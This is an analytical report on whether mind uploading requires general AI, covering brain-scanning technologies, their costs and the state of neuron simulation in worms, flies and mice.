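Narrow systems made much less progress on programming. Yampolskiy wrote that no program could write software outside strictly restricted domains. Language models now write working software from plain descriptions, after learning from an enormous range of text as well as code. They are clearly not narrow AI, whether or not they can do enough of what humans do to count as general AI.

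Defenders of the label can argue that it was right because only very broad systems solved the full versions of these tasks, and that seems partly true. But anyone in 1991 who concluded that useful translation would have to wait for human-level AI was wrong, because a restricted version turned out to be easier and still worth having. Uploading may offer fewer useful partial versions. People can order from a badly translated menu, but an inaccurate copy of a person may be no use to the person who wanted to survive. Narrow tools could still handle the individual steps of uploading, as they did stand-alone questions.

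The label also partly reflects what experts think at the time. In 2003, while working on the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, Luis von Ahn and colleagues defined a hard AI problem as one that no current program solves and that the AI community agrees is hard. Yampolskiy jokes about this reliance on researchers' opinion. Under this definition, a problem stops being hard as soon as somebody writes a program that solves it.

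### Four claims in one

Few people who write about uploading seem to call it "AI-complete". The nearest statements are mostly about whether uploading or AGI would come first. Shulman (2023), in *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'*, wrote that advanced AGI could quickly develop whole brain emulation. Shulman also warned that understanding pieces of the brain, such as the algorithms in its cortical columns (small repeating units of the cortex), could make brain-inspired AGI possible before anyone had emulated a particular person. Neither remark implies that humans could never develop emulation themselves.

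These are two different arguments, and the informal objection that uploading is AI-complete seems to combine four. The literature has no standard names for them and does not divide them as this report does below.

- **The result claim:** a working upload is itself a general intelligence in software, so achieving uploading means having one.
- **The knowledge claim:** what people must learn about the brain in order to upload it would be enough to build general AI.
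- **The labour claim:** the research is beyond humans with narrow tools, so general AI must do it.
- **The timing claim:** humans could achieve uploading without general AI, but general AI will arrive first.

Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. Shulman's warning about cortical columns combines the knowledge claim with the timing claim. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relies on something close to the knowledge claim. It argues that solving everything about emulation would be great, but that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems would be quite bad, because partial results would speed up AI. An essay in The New Atlantis says that emulation requires answering, "either explicitly or implicitly", what program the mind runs and which physical properties of the brain are irrelevant to it. If a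 copy's makers answer these questions only implicitly, they might learn very little from it.

Only the labour claim would make general AI strictly necessary. Sandberg and Bostrom evidently didn't accept it in 2008, since they concluded that human brain emulation could be possible before mid-century if technology trends continued and with enough funding.

The claims also have different practical consequences. Suppose governments enforced a fifty-year ban on general AI. If only the timing claim is true, the ban would give uploading the time it needs. If the labour claim is true, the ban would stop uploading too. If the knowledge claim is true, uploading labs would learn how to build general AI despite the ban.

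### Why the result claim proves so little

The result claim is the easiest of the four to accept, and many writers assume something like it. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, lists whole brain emulation as one of three major pathways to AGI, alongside building it from scratch and basing it loosely on the brain. *Replication Ethics* (2017) likewise describes emulation as one of the strategies proposed as serious contenders for reaching human-level AI. A University of Notre Dame lecture uses the prospect of brain emulation on a computer to argue that AI will exist, barring catastrophe. Yampolskiy goes further and suggests that human minds with extra memory and faster hardware would essentially be a "Universal Intelligence", which outperforms every other agent in every environment. That seems too strong, since thinking a thousand times faster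 would not make a person the best possible thinker.

If uploading is possible, an accurate upload of a capable adult would be general AI almost by definition, because it would run on a computer and could do what that adult could do. However, an upload that couldn't learn might not be general enough, and some people would refuse to call a copied human mind "artificial" because nobody designed its intelligence. *Feasible Mind Uploading* calls the goal "a machine mind, as it were", though one with a different purpose from ordinary AI.

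But it doesn't follow that anyone needs general AI beforehand. A reduction shows what you could do with a solution, not what you need in order to find it. For example, you can make a table of squares by adding successive odd numbers: 1, then 1 + 3 = 4, then 4 + 5 = 9, then 9 + 7 = 16. Someone who had never multiplied anything could fill a book this way, then use the broken-calculator trick to multiply.

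If people could scan a brain and run the copy using microscopes, tracing software and a good model of neurons, uploading would produce a general intelligence without requiring an artificial one first. Whether they can do this is an open question, and knowing that the finished upload would be intelligent doesn't help answer it. Complexity theory doesn't help much either, because it measures how much work a problem takes once you have a method, and the dispute about uploading is over how hard it is to find a method.

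The result claim implies that uploading can't come before all general AI, because the first accurate upload of a capable adult would itself be a general AI. But the plans for surviving AI need uploading to come before some other, more dangerous kind, and only the knowledge, labour and timing claims give a reason to think that it won't.

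## Can a human brain be recorded in enough detail?

Whether people could scan a brain without help from general AI depends partly on how much of it they have to record. At minimum, they would have to record the wiring, which requires images with voxels (three-dimensional pixels) about 10 to 20 nanometres wide, because the gap at a synapse is only 20 to 30 nanometres across. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that a human brain would fill about 1.5 × 10^20 voxels at 20 nanometres. If a photograph of the Earth's entire surface had that many pixels, each pixel would be less than 2 millimetres wide.

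A scan may also have to record membrane proteins, molecules in a cell's outer membrane that help determine how strongly one neuron affects the next. Some are receptors, which turn a chemical signal from another neuron into an electrical one. Others are ion channels, which shape and end the neuron's electrical pulse. Two synapses could look identical in a photograph but contain different mixtures of these proteins. The fastest imaging methods can't tell the proteins apart, so they won't be enough on their own if a scan needs this information.

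### Can a scan leave out the slow chemistry?

In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, davidad argues that a scan can ignore most of the brain's chemistry. People react quickly, so individual neurons must respond even more quickly. In that time, molecules can drift only across the tiny gap at a synapse, so everything else involved in a fast reaction must be electrical. Electrical signals need a voltage difference, which in brain tissue can exist only across a membrane. So thinking depends on what happens at membranes and synapses, and a scan can skip the chemical marks on DNA, the networks that switch genes on and off, and the scaffolding inside cells.

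davidad thinks a scan needs to record more than the shapes and connections of neurons, though some people conclude that those are enough. There are probably dozens of kinds of membrane protein that affect signals differently, so the scan should also measure how densely each kind is packed all over every neuron. davidad gave about a 70% chance that these proteins would be a serious obstacle, and about a 30% chance that glia, the brain cells that aren't neurons, would be.

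Several commenters objected to the argument from speed. One wrote that most of the thinking people care about takes more than five minutes and may need changes slower than electrical signals. Another gave the example of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which can learn to prefer different temperatures, partly by changing the signalling proteins inside a neuron. This change takes several hours and requires the cell to make new protein. A scan of membranes and synapses might miss it.

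The argument works well for a second or so of thought. Slow chemistry hardly changes in that time, so a model can treat it as fixed. Its effects on fast signals should mostly show up in the membrane proteins that davidad already wants to measure. But an upload meant to live for years would also need the slow chemistry to start in the right state. Researchers might be able to infer much of that state from a cell's type, but nobody knows how much they would have to measure in each person. Many molecules could matter. Studies of the mouse brain have found between 500 and 850 peptides, which are small molecules, and about half of these peptides belong to a known family of chemical signals.

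The scan might also be simpler than davidad expects. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has suggested that the human brain has only a few hundred types of neuron, that each type behaves roughly the same way at all its synapses, and that researchers could recognise the types by shape. davidad doubts this because memories seem to depend on the number of receptors at particular synapses. But the size of a synapse might indicate how many receptors it has. To find out, researchers would have to measure proteins and shapes together in samples from every area of the brain, so they would need some protein imaging even if the full scan turned out not to require it.

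### Electron microscopy

Almost all synapse-level connectomes so far come from electron microscopes. Researchers first stain the tissue with heavy metals such as osmium, which make the outlines of cells stand out. Some labs then cut the tissue into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick and photograph each one. Others photograph the top of a block, shave off a thin layer with a diamond knife or a beam of ions, and photograph the new surface, repeating this until no tissue is left.

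Davi Bock's lab took 21 million images for the fruit fly connectome, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). A human brain has about 30 million times the volume of a fly's, so imaging one at the same rate would take around 600 trillion images.

The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller beams that scan side by side. They can record 3.6 billion voxels per second in bursts, but pauses and sample changes bring the average down to between 100 and 200 million. At 200 million voxels per second each, 20 of these machines would need about four years to image one mouse brain at 10 nanometres.

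Electron microscopes don't show which receptors or ion channels a synapse has, and they often miss the direct electrical connections between cells, where the gap is only about 2 nanometres. If davidad is right about membrane proteins, even a perfect wiring diagram of someone's brain made with an electron microscope could lack much of what they had learned.

### Expansion microscopy

Light microscopes blur together objects less than about 250 nanometres apart, because light waves spread. Expansion microscopy gets around this by enlarging the tissue. Researchers soak a slice of preserved brain in chemicals that form a gel throughout it, loosen the proteins so they can move apart, and add water. The gel swells evenly and carries the proteins with it. Labs routinely expand tissue 4 to 16 times in each dimension, and some methods reach 40. At 16 times, the volume grows about 4,000-fold.

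The best evidence that this could replace electron microscopy comes from LICONN, a method that Tavakoli and colleagues published in 2025. They expanded mouse brain tissue about 16-fold, stained all its protein, and imaged it with a standard laboratory microscope. Zanichelli and colleagues report a resolution of about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth, which was enough to trace neurons about as accurately as with electron microscopes. The sample was only a thousandth of a cubic millimetre and took 6.5 hours to image.

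LICONN can also label particular proteins in the same images, which shows whether a synapse excites or inhibits the next neuron. Tavakoli's group then trained software to predict the locations of some of these proteins from shape alone, and its predictions were accurate. This suggests that shape can reveal some of a synapse's chemistry. But every synapse of a given type has these marker proteins, so predicting where they are is easier than predicting how many receptors of each kind one synapse has.

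davidad suggested two ways to label many proteins at once. One is to wash out the first set of labels, add another set, and repeat. The other is to join several dyes into one label, so that each protein gets its own combination of colours, like a barcode. Kang and colleagues have since used repeated staining to see more than 20 proteins in one piece of mouse brain. That is close to the dozens davidad wants, but each round means staining and imaging the tissue again. With three colours per round, thirty proteins would take ten passes over the whole brain.

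### Barcodes for neurons

Researchers also use "barcode" for a label that identifies an entire neuron, which makes the neuron easier to trace. In PRISM, a system from the nonprofit E11 Bio, viruses carry the genes for 18 marker proteins into the brain, and each neuron makes its own combination of them. This combination is the neuron's barcode, which researchers read after expanding the tissue. If a slice is missing, they can look for the same barcode on the other side to find where a neuron continues. In a test on about 10 million cubic microns of mouse brain, PRISM made automatic tracing eight times as accurate and could match fragments across gaps of hundreds of microns.

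A human brain would need more combinations of markers. Twenty-five markers, each either present or absent, give about 33 million. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that about 10 million human neurons, or roughly one in 8,000, would still share a barcode with a neuron they connect to. The neurons' positions would help tell many of these apart.

The bigger problem for uploading is that neurons must make the marker proteins while they are alive. Before dying, a person would need gene therapy that reached nearly every neuron. One of the better viruses for delivering it reaches 5% to 20% of the cells in the brain when injected into the bloodstream. These barcodes also can't help anyone whose brain is already in storage.

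### Synchrotron X-rays

A synchrotron is a particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays. The X-rays can pass through several millimetres of tissue, so researchers can photograph a sample from many angles and compute a three-dimensional image, much as a hospital CT scanner does. This method requires far fewer cuts than electron microscopy, and researchers can often image the same sample again with another method.

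In 2023 Bosch and colleagues used X-rays to see individual synapses, at a resolution better than 40 nanometres. They had to keep the sample extremely cold and embed it in a special resin to protect it from the radiation. Imaging of large volumes is much coarser. SYNAPSE, a collaboration of synchrotrons in the Asia-Pacific region, plans to map a human brain at 300 nanometres, which is enough to show cells and long-distance fibres but not synapses. Expanding the tissue before imaging could make synapses visible, but for a whole brain this is still only a proposal.

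X-rays are also poor at identifying proteins, because few atoms could serve as distinct labels under X-rays, whereas many dyes glow in different colours of visible light. A synchrotron scan would therefore suit uploading only if the size and shape of synapses turn out to be enough information.

### Why not scan a living brain?

All of these methods start with a dead brain. Scanning a living one would require imaging synapses through the skull and several centimetres of tissue. Light scatters too much for this, and even the best microscopes can pick out single cells only to a depth of 1 to 1.5 millimetres. MRI reaches the whole brain, but functional MRI averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. X-rays pass through bone easily, but a dose high enough to show synapses damages even dead tissue and would harm a living person much more.

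Electrodes can record single neurons, but only nearby ones. In one study of eight people having brain surgery, the probe recorded at most about 100 neurons at once, and the brain kept moving with each heartbeat and breath. Zanichelli and colleagues think the trade-off between detail and coverage of the whole brain is probably fundamental, which would mean no one will ever record every neuron in a living human brain. The main exception they mention is "neural dust", tiny sensors scattered through the brain, which they call speculative.

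Preserved tissue is much easier to work with than living tissue because it stays still, and researchers can cut it up and take as many years as they need. The main difficulty in mapping the structure of a whole human brain is therefore scale.

### How many microscopes would it take?

When a participant in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* asked how the microscopes could cost over $100 billion, davidad worked it out step by step:

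1. The human central nervous system has a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres.
2. Expanding it 11 times in each dimension multiplies the volume by 1,331, which gives about 1.9 cubic metres.
3. A light-sheet microscope, which lights up one thin layer of tissue at a time, covers about 10,000 cubic microns per second. It would need 1.9 × 10^14 seconds, or about 6 million years.
4. Finishing in ten years would therefore take about 600,000 microscopes.
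5. At $200,000 each, they would cost $120 billion.

With one microscope per square metre, the lab would be about 780 metres on each side. The discussion's cost estimate for the whole project was around $500 billion over 15 years.

Mass production would probably lower the price. One participant assumed the price falls by 20% each time the number built doubles. Going from one microscope to 600,000 takes about 19 doublings, so the last ones would cost 1.4% as much as the first. This estimate is too optimistic if $200,000 is the price of a commercial product, because some of those doublings have already happened.

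davidad then did the same calculation for synchrotrons. They image a cubic millimetre in about 600 seconds, and davidad expected further research to cut that to 60. The expanded brain would then take roughly 3,000 years on one beamline (a station where the X-rays come out). Finishing in ten years would take 300 beamlines at $10 million each, or $3 billion.

These estimates differ by a factor of 40, mainly because the machines work at such different speeds. The table compares them with some other options for the same 1,400 cubic centimetres of brain, using the speeds and prices that Zanichelli and colleagues report. The figures cover only one pass over the tissue and the cost of buying the machines.

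| Method | Original tissue per machine (cubic microns per second) | Machines needed to finish in ten years | Cost of machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| davidad's light-sheet microscopes | 7.5 | 600,000 | $120 billion |
| LICONN at the speed achieved | 43 | 100,000 | $20 billion, at davidad's price per microscope |
| 91-beam electron microscopes | 200 | 22,000 | $11–220 billion |
| LICONN tissue with a much faster light-sheet microscope | 2,400 | 1,900 | $0.3–0.5 billion |
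| davidad's synchrotron beamlines | 12,500 | 300 | $3 billion |
| Beamlines at SYNAPSE's target speed | 150,000 | 30 | $0.3 billion |

The fourth row assumes that researchers can combine LICONN's tissue preparation with the speed of ExA-SPIM, a microscope that records 946 million voxels per second and costs $175,000 to $250,000. ExA-SPIM reached that speed at a resolution of about 250 nanometres, which is far too coarse to trace every neuron, and nobody has shown that it could go as fast with much finer detail. If it could, the microscopes needed to finish in one year would cost only $3 billion to $5 billion. This option is the most attractive because it would keep the ability to label proteins, but ten rounds of staining would multiply the imaging time by ten.

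Much the same is true of the synchrotrons. SYNAPSE has already reached one cubic millimetre per minute, the speed davidad hoped for, and its next phase is meant to be 12 times faster. But these speeds are for unexpanded tissue, and the scan would show hardly any molecular detail. The low figures are useful as targets, but it would be a mistake to budget for them.

### What does a finished neuron cost?

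Another approach is to look at how much researchers have paid per neuron for finished connectomes, including tracing and correcting errors. Zanichelli and colleagues put this cost at about $16,000 for the first roundworm connectome in 1986 and around $100 for recent work on zebrafish larvae. Their chart shows it falling towards $1 by 2030. The chart also marks a budget of $100 billion for a human connectome, which is about $1.16 per neuron.

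Cost per neuron is a poor way to compare species because some brains have much more tissue per neuron than others. A fly's brain has about 300 to 600 cubic microns per neuron, while a human brain has about 16,000. A human neuron therefore takes far more imaging than a fly's, so a price of $1 per neuron for small animals wouldn't mean $1 per neuron for people.

Imaging a human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would also produce at least 2 zettabytes of data. All the storage in the world in 2025 came to around 16 zettabytes. The Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre in Seattle, says this much data makes it impossible to image a whole human brain with electron microscopes. Its researchers are instead mapping only the larger nerve fibres, at lower resolution. They point out that nobody has yet followed a single fibre from start to finish through the human brain's white matter,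 the tissue that carries its long-distance connections.

The amount of data doesn't seem to make recording a human brain impossible. Researchers have compressed electron microscope images 128-fold and could still trace the neurons. The same compression would reduce the images of a human brain to about 20 exabytes. Over a year-long scan, the compressed data would arrive at about 5 terabits per second, and Google has data centres that move 13,000 terabits per second internally. However, compression that leaves neurons traceable might discard other details that an upload needs.

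### How far has anyone got?

Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain yet. IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* reports that, as of September 2026, the connectome with the most neurons was a male fruit fly's, with about 166,000. A mouse has about 400 times as many. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the whole, and current projects aim to map ten cubic millimetres. The largest mapped piece of human brain is also about one cubic millimetre, which is less than a millionth of the whole.

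Any price for a mouse connectome is therefore a projection. *Scaling up connectomics*, a report from the British research charity Wellcome, recommends mapping a whole mouse brain as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years. It assumes 20 electron microscopes running for about five years, with imaging alone costing $200 million to $300 million. In an essay for Asimov Press, Schons argues that expansion microscopy, barcodes and better tracing software now make it possible to do the entire job in about five years for $100 million. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* lists those figures as E11 Bio's own goal. A developer's goal for an unfinished tool is weak evidence, so $100 million is probably close to the minimum.

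A human brain has about 2,800 times the volume of a mouse brain. Scaling up Wellcome's imaging costs by volume gives $560 billion to $840 billion, and scaling up Schons's figure gives $280 billion. Both estimates are well above most of the costs in the table, partly because a scan requires people to run and repair the machines and prepare the tissue, in addition to the machines themselves. Scanning on that scale should cost much less per cubic millimetre than scanning the first mouse brain, so these totals are probably too high. A first human scan seems more likely to cost tens or hundreds of billions of dollars than $300 million.

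### Which obstacles are physical?

Better ideas could make much of this easier. Smarter researchers might find that a scan needs to record only five proteins instead of fifty, or design a microscope a hundred times faster. They would still have to process every cubic millimetre of a real brain, and some of that work takes time however clever they are.

The preserving chemicals have to reach all of the tissue before it decays. Then a person or robot has to cut it. Samples about a millimetre thick work well, but cutting them smoothly gets harder as brains get bigger. E11 Bio (2025) noted that no one had traced neurons through even a one-millimetre cube of sliced tissue, and that a mouse brain would require tracing about 500 such cubes. A human brain would require about 1.4 million.

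Software can hide some of the damage from cutting. In International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*, Michał Januszewski of Google explains that blocks of fly brain don't quite meet when researchers put the images back together, so a generative AI model fills in the seams. This makes the neurons easier to trace, but the filling is a guess, and the model can't recover the strength of a synapse that the knife destroyed.

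Staining and expansion are slow too, because the chemicals have to soak through the tissue. One expansion method takes four to five days from preserving the sample to imaging it. Labs could process thousands of samples in parallel, but each would still take days.

The machines would also have to be built. Zanichelli and colleagues compare the facilities needed to map a human connectome to modern semiconductor plants, with thousands of microscopes or entire synchrotrons working in parallel. davidad thinks manufacturing the microscopes and keeping them running would be the hardest part of the project to automate. A superintelligence might eventually invent something much better. One participant in the discussion imagined a chip covered in sensors that would take tissue apart and identify its molecules, but the superintelligence would have to build that chip using existing factories.

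Finally, each person has only one brain to scan. If researchers later discover that they should have recorded another protein, the tissue may already be gone. They would want to practise on whole mouse brains first, then probably on monkey brains, and the chemistry and imaging would determine how long each attempt took.

These obstacles would slow down a superintelligence as well as a human team, but overcoming them doesn't require a superintelligence. People already preserve, slice, stain and image brain tissue, and most of what they lack is money, machines and practice. The difficulty of imaging therefore gives little support to the labour claim, that the research is beyond humans with narrow tools. It gives more support to the timing claim, because a project this large could easily take decades.

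## Can a recorded brain be made to run as the person?

However good the scan, a wiring map can't run without a functional model, the rules for how each neuron and synapse responds and changes.

An experiment on the roundworm *C. elegans* gives some idea of how much a wiring map leaves out. Randi and colleagues used light to activate single neurons in the worm's head and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that signals often travelled differently than expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals outside their synapses.

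A good scan may show some of the missing information. Holler and colleagues recorded from neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then imaged the same kind of tissue with electron microscopes, and found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength. Most of the other rules have to come from experiments on living cells.

### From one equation to a branching cell

The simplest common model of a neuron that fires is called leaky integrate-and-fire. It works like a leaky bucket. Input fills it, it drains all the time, and when the level reaches a certain mark, the neuron fires and the level drops back. The equation is

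τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R I

where

- V is the voltage across the neuron's outer membrane, and dV/dt is how fast it changes,
- V_rest is the voltage the neuron settles at without input,
- I is the current coming in from other neurons,
- R is the membrane's resistance, which sets how far a given current can move the voltage,
- τ (tau) is the time constant, which sets how quickly the voltage rises and leaks away.

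When V reaches a threshold, the model records a spike and resets V.

Suppose a neuron rests at −70 millivolts, fires at −50, resets to −70, and has a time constant of 20 milliseconds. A steady current that can raise the voltage by 15 millivolts never makes it fire, because the voltage levels off at −55. A current that can raise it by 25 millivolts reaches the threshold after about 32 milliseconds, so the neuron fires about 31 times per second.

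A computer needs only 4 to 40 arithmetic operations to simulate this model neuron for a millisecond, so large simulations often use it. But the model ignores the neuron's shape, and it spikes only because the modeller wrote in a threshold. In the model that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952, based on the squid's giant nerve fibre, the equations themselves produce the spikes. The model tracks separate sodium, potassium and leak currents, and its sodium and potassium channels open and close as the voltage changes. Simulating it takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond.

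Real neurons also have long branches, and the voltage can differ between them. Multi-compartment models divide the cell into segments, each with its own voltage and channels, and let current flow between neighbouring segments. In such a model, a branch can produce a small spike that never reaches the cell body, or respond strongly only when two inputs arrive together. Some models have thousands of compartments, although Zanichelli and colleagues note that two to five may often be enough.

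Adding detail to a neuron model takes more computing time and also requires finding a value for every kind of channel in every compartment. Very different sets of values can produce the same recorded output, so a model can match all the recordings with the wrong values. The error may only appear when the model receives an input that nobody tested.

### What changes in a brain, and how fast?

The rules get harder to study as the timescale gets longer.

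| Process | Timescale | How well is it known? |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes and the currents they cause at synapses | Milliseconds | The equations are well tested, but the values for most individual cells are missing |
| Short-term plasticity, in which a synapse weakens or strengthens with recent use | Milliseconds to seconds | Simple models fit the experiments well |
| Neuromodulation, in which chemicals change how whole circuits respond | Seconds to hours | Researchers have identified many of the chemicals but measured few of their effects |
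| Long-term plasticity, in which synapses stay stronger or weaker | Minutes to days | Rules reproduce particular laboratory experiments |
| Rewiring, in which neurons grow and remove connections | Days to weeks | Mostly beyond what anyone can track |

The Tsodyks-Markram model, a standard model of short-term plasticity, gives each synapse a store of resources that runs down with use and then refills. For example, if every spike uses half of what is left, and a second spike arrives before any refilling, the second has half the effect of the first. The model is crude, but it fits real synapses well.

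Neuromodulation is much more complicated. Even the worm has over 300 neuropeptides, which are small signalling molecules, and researchers have identified 461 pairings between them and receptors. Some neuropeptides act within seconds and others over hours. Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation of the worm that included them.

The best-known rule for long-term plasticity depends on timing. A synapse gets stronger if the sending neuron fires a few tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after. Inputs that help cause a spike therefore gain influence. Simple versions of this rule don't explain why rapid firing and bursts have different effects from single spikes. Newer versions take several spikes into account or simulate the flow of calcium into the synapse, which triggers the change.

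### The worm

*C. elegans* has 302 neurons by the usual count, and researchers published its connectome in 1986. Forty years later, nobody has a faithful emulation of it. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, built a simulated worm that can crawl, but its body sent no sensory signals back to its neurons.

BAAIWorm, from 2024, closed that loop. Zhao and colleagues modelled 136 of the worm's neurons in detail, with segments less than 2 micrometres long and 14 types of ion channel, and connected them to a soft body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, much as real worms do. However, the team could check its single-neuron models against electrical recordings for only five neurons, and had to derive the rest by grouping similar cells. It also used software to adjust the synapses until the network's activity resembled that of real worms. BAAIWorm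 is therefore good evidence that a detailed model can behave like a worm, but weaker evidence that anyone could build the right model from a scan.

Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms instead of modeling the biology. The best network could predict neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. They estimated from scaling trends that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from around 8,400 worms.

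The worm does not prove that connectomes are nearly useless, as people sometimes claim. Most of its neurons seem to use gradual voltage changes instead of spikes, so leaky integrate-and-fire models suit it badly. Its squirming makes the neurons hard to follow under a microscope, and the technique of activating them with light only reached worms in 2005. Modellers therefore had the map for decades without the recordings to go with it. Modellers building an upload would have the same problem, because nobody expects ever to record most of the neurons in a living human brain.

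The worm also shows the difference between copying a species and copying an individual. The 1986 connectome combined several animals, and up to 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. A composite model that behaves like a worm is a success for biology, but a model that combined several people's brains would not reproduce any one of those people.

### The fly

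The fruit fly model by Philip Shiu and colleagues has had the most success so far. Its predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming, were 91% correct. It uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, and the number of synapses between two neurons sets how strongly one affects the other. The modellers used software predictions of which chemical each neuron releases to decide whether it excites or inhibits other neurons. They treated dopamine and serotonin as simply excitatory, which leaves out most of what those chemicals do.

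Shiu's team tested the predictions by checking whether the neurons that became active in the model also became active in living flies, whether silencing a neuron stopped the behaviour, and whether activating it with light was enough to start the behaviour. The team also used the model to discover that a little-studied group of taste neurons inhibits feeding.

The team tested these predictions in real animals, and some could easily have failed. Still, the team had used the feeding circuit to set the model's one fitted number, so the grooming results are more independent evidence. The 91% score is for short chains of cause and effect, from a sense organ to a movement, so we can infer little from it about what the fly would do over an afternoon.

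Lappalainen and colleagues found another way to fill in missing values. They built a network of about 45,000 neurons from the wiring of the fly's visual system, then trained it to detect motion in film clips. After training, its neurons responded to many of the same things as real ones, such as movement in one direction. This works because researchers know what that circuit does. It's much less clear what task you would use to train a circuit that holds one person's memories of school.

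In March 2026, Eon Systems combined these two models with a virtual body and announced that it had uploaded a fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds:

1. Something happens in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar or dust settling on the antennae, and the software activates the matching sensory neurons.
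2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The software reads a handful of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain. Two of them control steering, for example, and one type controls forward speed.
4. Controllers in the body, trained to imitate real flies, turn those commands into movements of its 87 joints, which changes what the fly senses next.

Eon's fly has no nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord, which has about 33,000 neurons in a real male fly. A real fly also has over 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and they mostly work in groups. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each command should affect the simulated body. The visual model shown beside the fly in the video hardly affects what the fly does. The simulation also largely lacks learning, hunger and hormones.

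The 91% figure comes from the published brain model of Philip Shiu, who also worked on this fly. Eon's technical account gives no accuracy figure for the brain and body together, so the 91% does not measure how closely the virtual fly resembles a real one.

The company calls the result a first step and accepts that it doesn't prove wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does. Critics were harsher, partly because far more people saw the announcement than the technical account. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that the body already has walking and grooming built in, so almost any signal, even random noise, could produce fly-like behavior. The virtual world is also so simple that there may be only one sensible thing to do at each moment.

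This objection seems right about the video. An easy test would be to scramble the connectome and run the fly again. If it still finds its banana and cleans its antennae, the wiring contributed little to its behavior. But the objection doesn't apply to the original brain model, which researchers tested against living flies without a virtual body that could hide the model's mistakes.

### Mice and humans

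For larger brains, computing power is far ahead of the data needed to make a copy. In late 2025, the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers simulated a whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses, on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. But the simulation couldn't be a copy of any mouse's cortex, because nobody has mapped a whole one at the level of synapses.

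An earlier, smaller model from the same institute shows how hard it is to know when a simulation is right. Billeh and colleagues modelled a piece of mouse visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons and 179,000 simpler ones around them. They adjusted its connections until the neurons fired like those in living mice, and some of its predictions about the wiring later turned out to be correct. In 2023, Rimehaug and colleagues compared the model with the pattern of electric currents across the layers of cortex and found that it had been producing roughly the right spikes from partly wrong currents. To correct the currents, they had to change the connection strengths and add feedback from other areas.

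Simulations have also reached human scale. One, by Lu and colleagues, had 86 billion simplified neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, and ran on 14,000 graphics chips. Its wiring came from brain scans made up of units 3 millimetres wide, each containing a very large number of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues describe such efforts as feasibility studies. The simulations show that a computer can handle that many neurons, but they don't contain any person's memories.

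### Why is plasticity the largest unknown?

Nearly all of these simulations keep long-term synaptic strengths fixed while they run. An upload built the same way might talk sensibly for a few minutes, but it couldn't remember the conversation afterwards.

Adding a learning rule is easy, but a slightly wrong rule can do more harm than none. Suppose the rule weakens the synapses that store old memories by 2% a day more than it should. Nobody would notice the error on the first day, but after a month those synapses would have lost about 45% of their strength.

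Brains may tolerate some error, since people often recover surprisingly well from losing brain tissue, and artificial neural networks keep working after engineers delete many of their connections or round off their numbers. But random errors tend to cancel out, whereas an error in the rule for one type of synapse pushes every synapse of that type in the same direction. Such an error is probably more like a drug than an injury. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, boost the response of one kind of receptor, and at high enough doses people can hold a conversation and remember nothing of it the next day. A small mistake in an upload's chemistry could leave it in a similar state permanently.

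To find the right rules, researchers would need a great many before-and-after measurements of synapses. Each would record the synapse's type and initial state, the signals it received, the chemicals present, and its state at a later time, such as six hours afterward. The methods that show a synapse in full molecular detail destroy it, so they can't measure the same synapse both before and after. Microscopes can follow some synapses in living animals, but in much less detail and only near the surface of the brain.

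One way around this is to grow large numbers of similar neurons in dishes, give them the same stimulation, and preserve them at different times. If each measurement cost $100, a million would cost $100 million and a hundred million would cost $10 billion. Nobody knows which number of measurements is closer to what's needed. The answer depends on whether each type of synapse follows its own fairly simple rule or everything depends on context, including contexts like sleep that are absent in a dish. Another way is to simulate the molecules inside a synapse and derive the rule from chemistry. But simulations that follow every atom cover at most a few microseconds, so researchers would have to feed the results into much coarser models to predict changes over hours.

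Researchers would still need experiments on whole animals to check that rules learned in a dish hold in a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to collect activity, wiring and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish and flies, then learn how structure predicts function. Haspel and colleagues have proposed systematically stimulating the worm's neurons to work out what each one does, which they expect to take thousands of hours of experiments.

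Most of this work needs doing only once. People differ greatly in their wiring, but the molecules that change their synapses are largely the same, apart from genetic variation that researchers would have to measure. But the research is open-ended, whereas in imaging people mostly know what to do and lack the money. The labour claim, that uploading is beyond humans with narrow tools, is therefore most plausible here. Whether a model needs a theory of the mind as well as rules for synapses is a separate question. Even a very clever researcher would have to wait months for human neurons to mature in a dish.

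### How would anyone know it was the same person after a month?

Scanning destroys the brain, so there would be no original to compare with the upload. Even if the original survived, the two would soon have different experiences and diverge. Small differences in a brain's activity can also grow quickly, so even a perfect copy wouldn't match the original spike for spike for long.

Sandberg and Bostrom suggested accepting any error smaller than the brain's own noise, meaning how much its activity varies when the same thing happens twice. This is sensible for short experiments, because you can show a fish the same moving stripes a hundred times and measure the variation. But you can't measure the variation over a month of a person's life this way, because the person can't live through the same month again.

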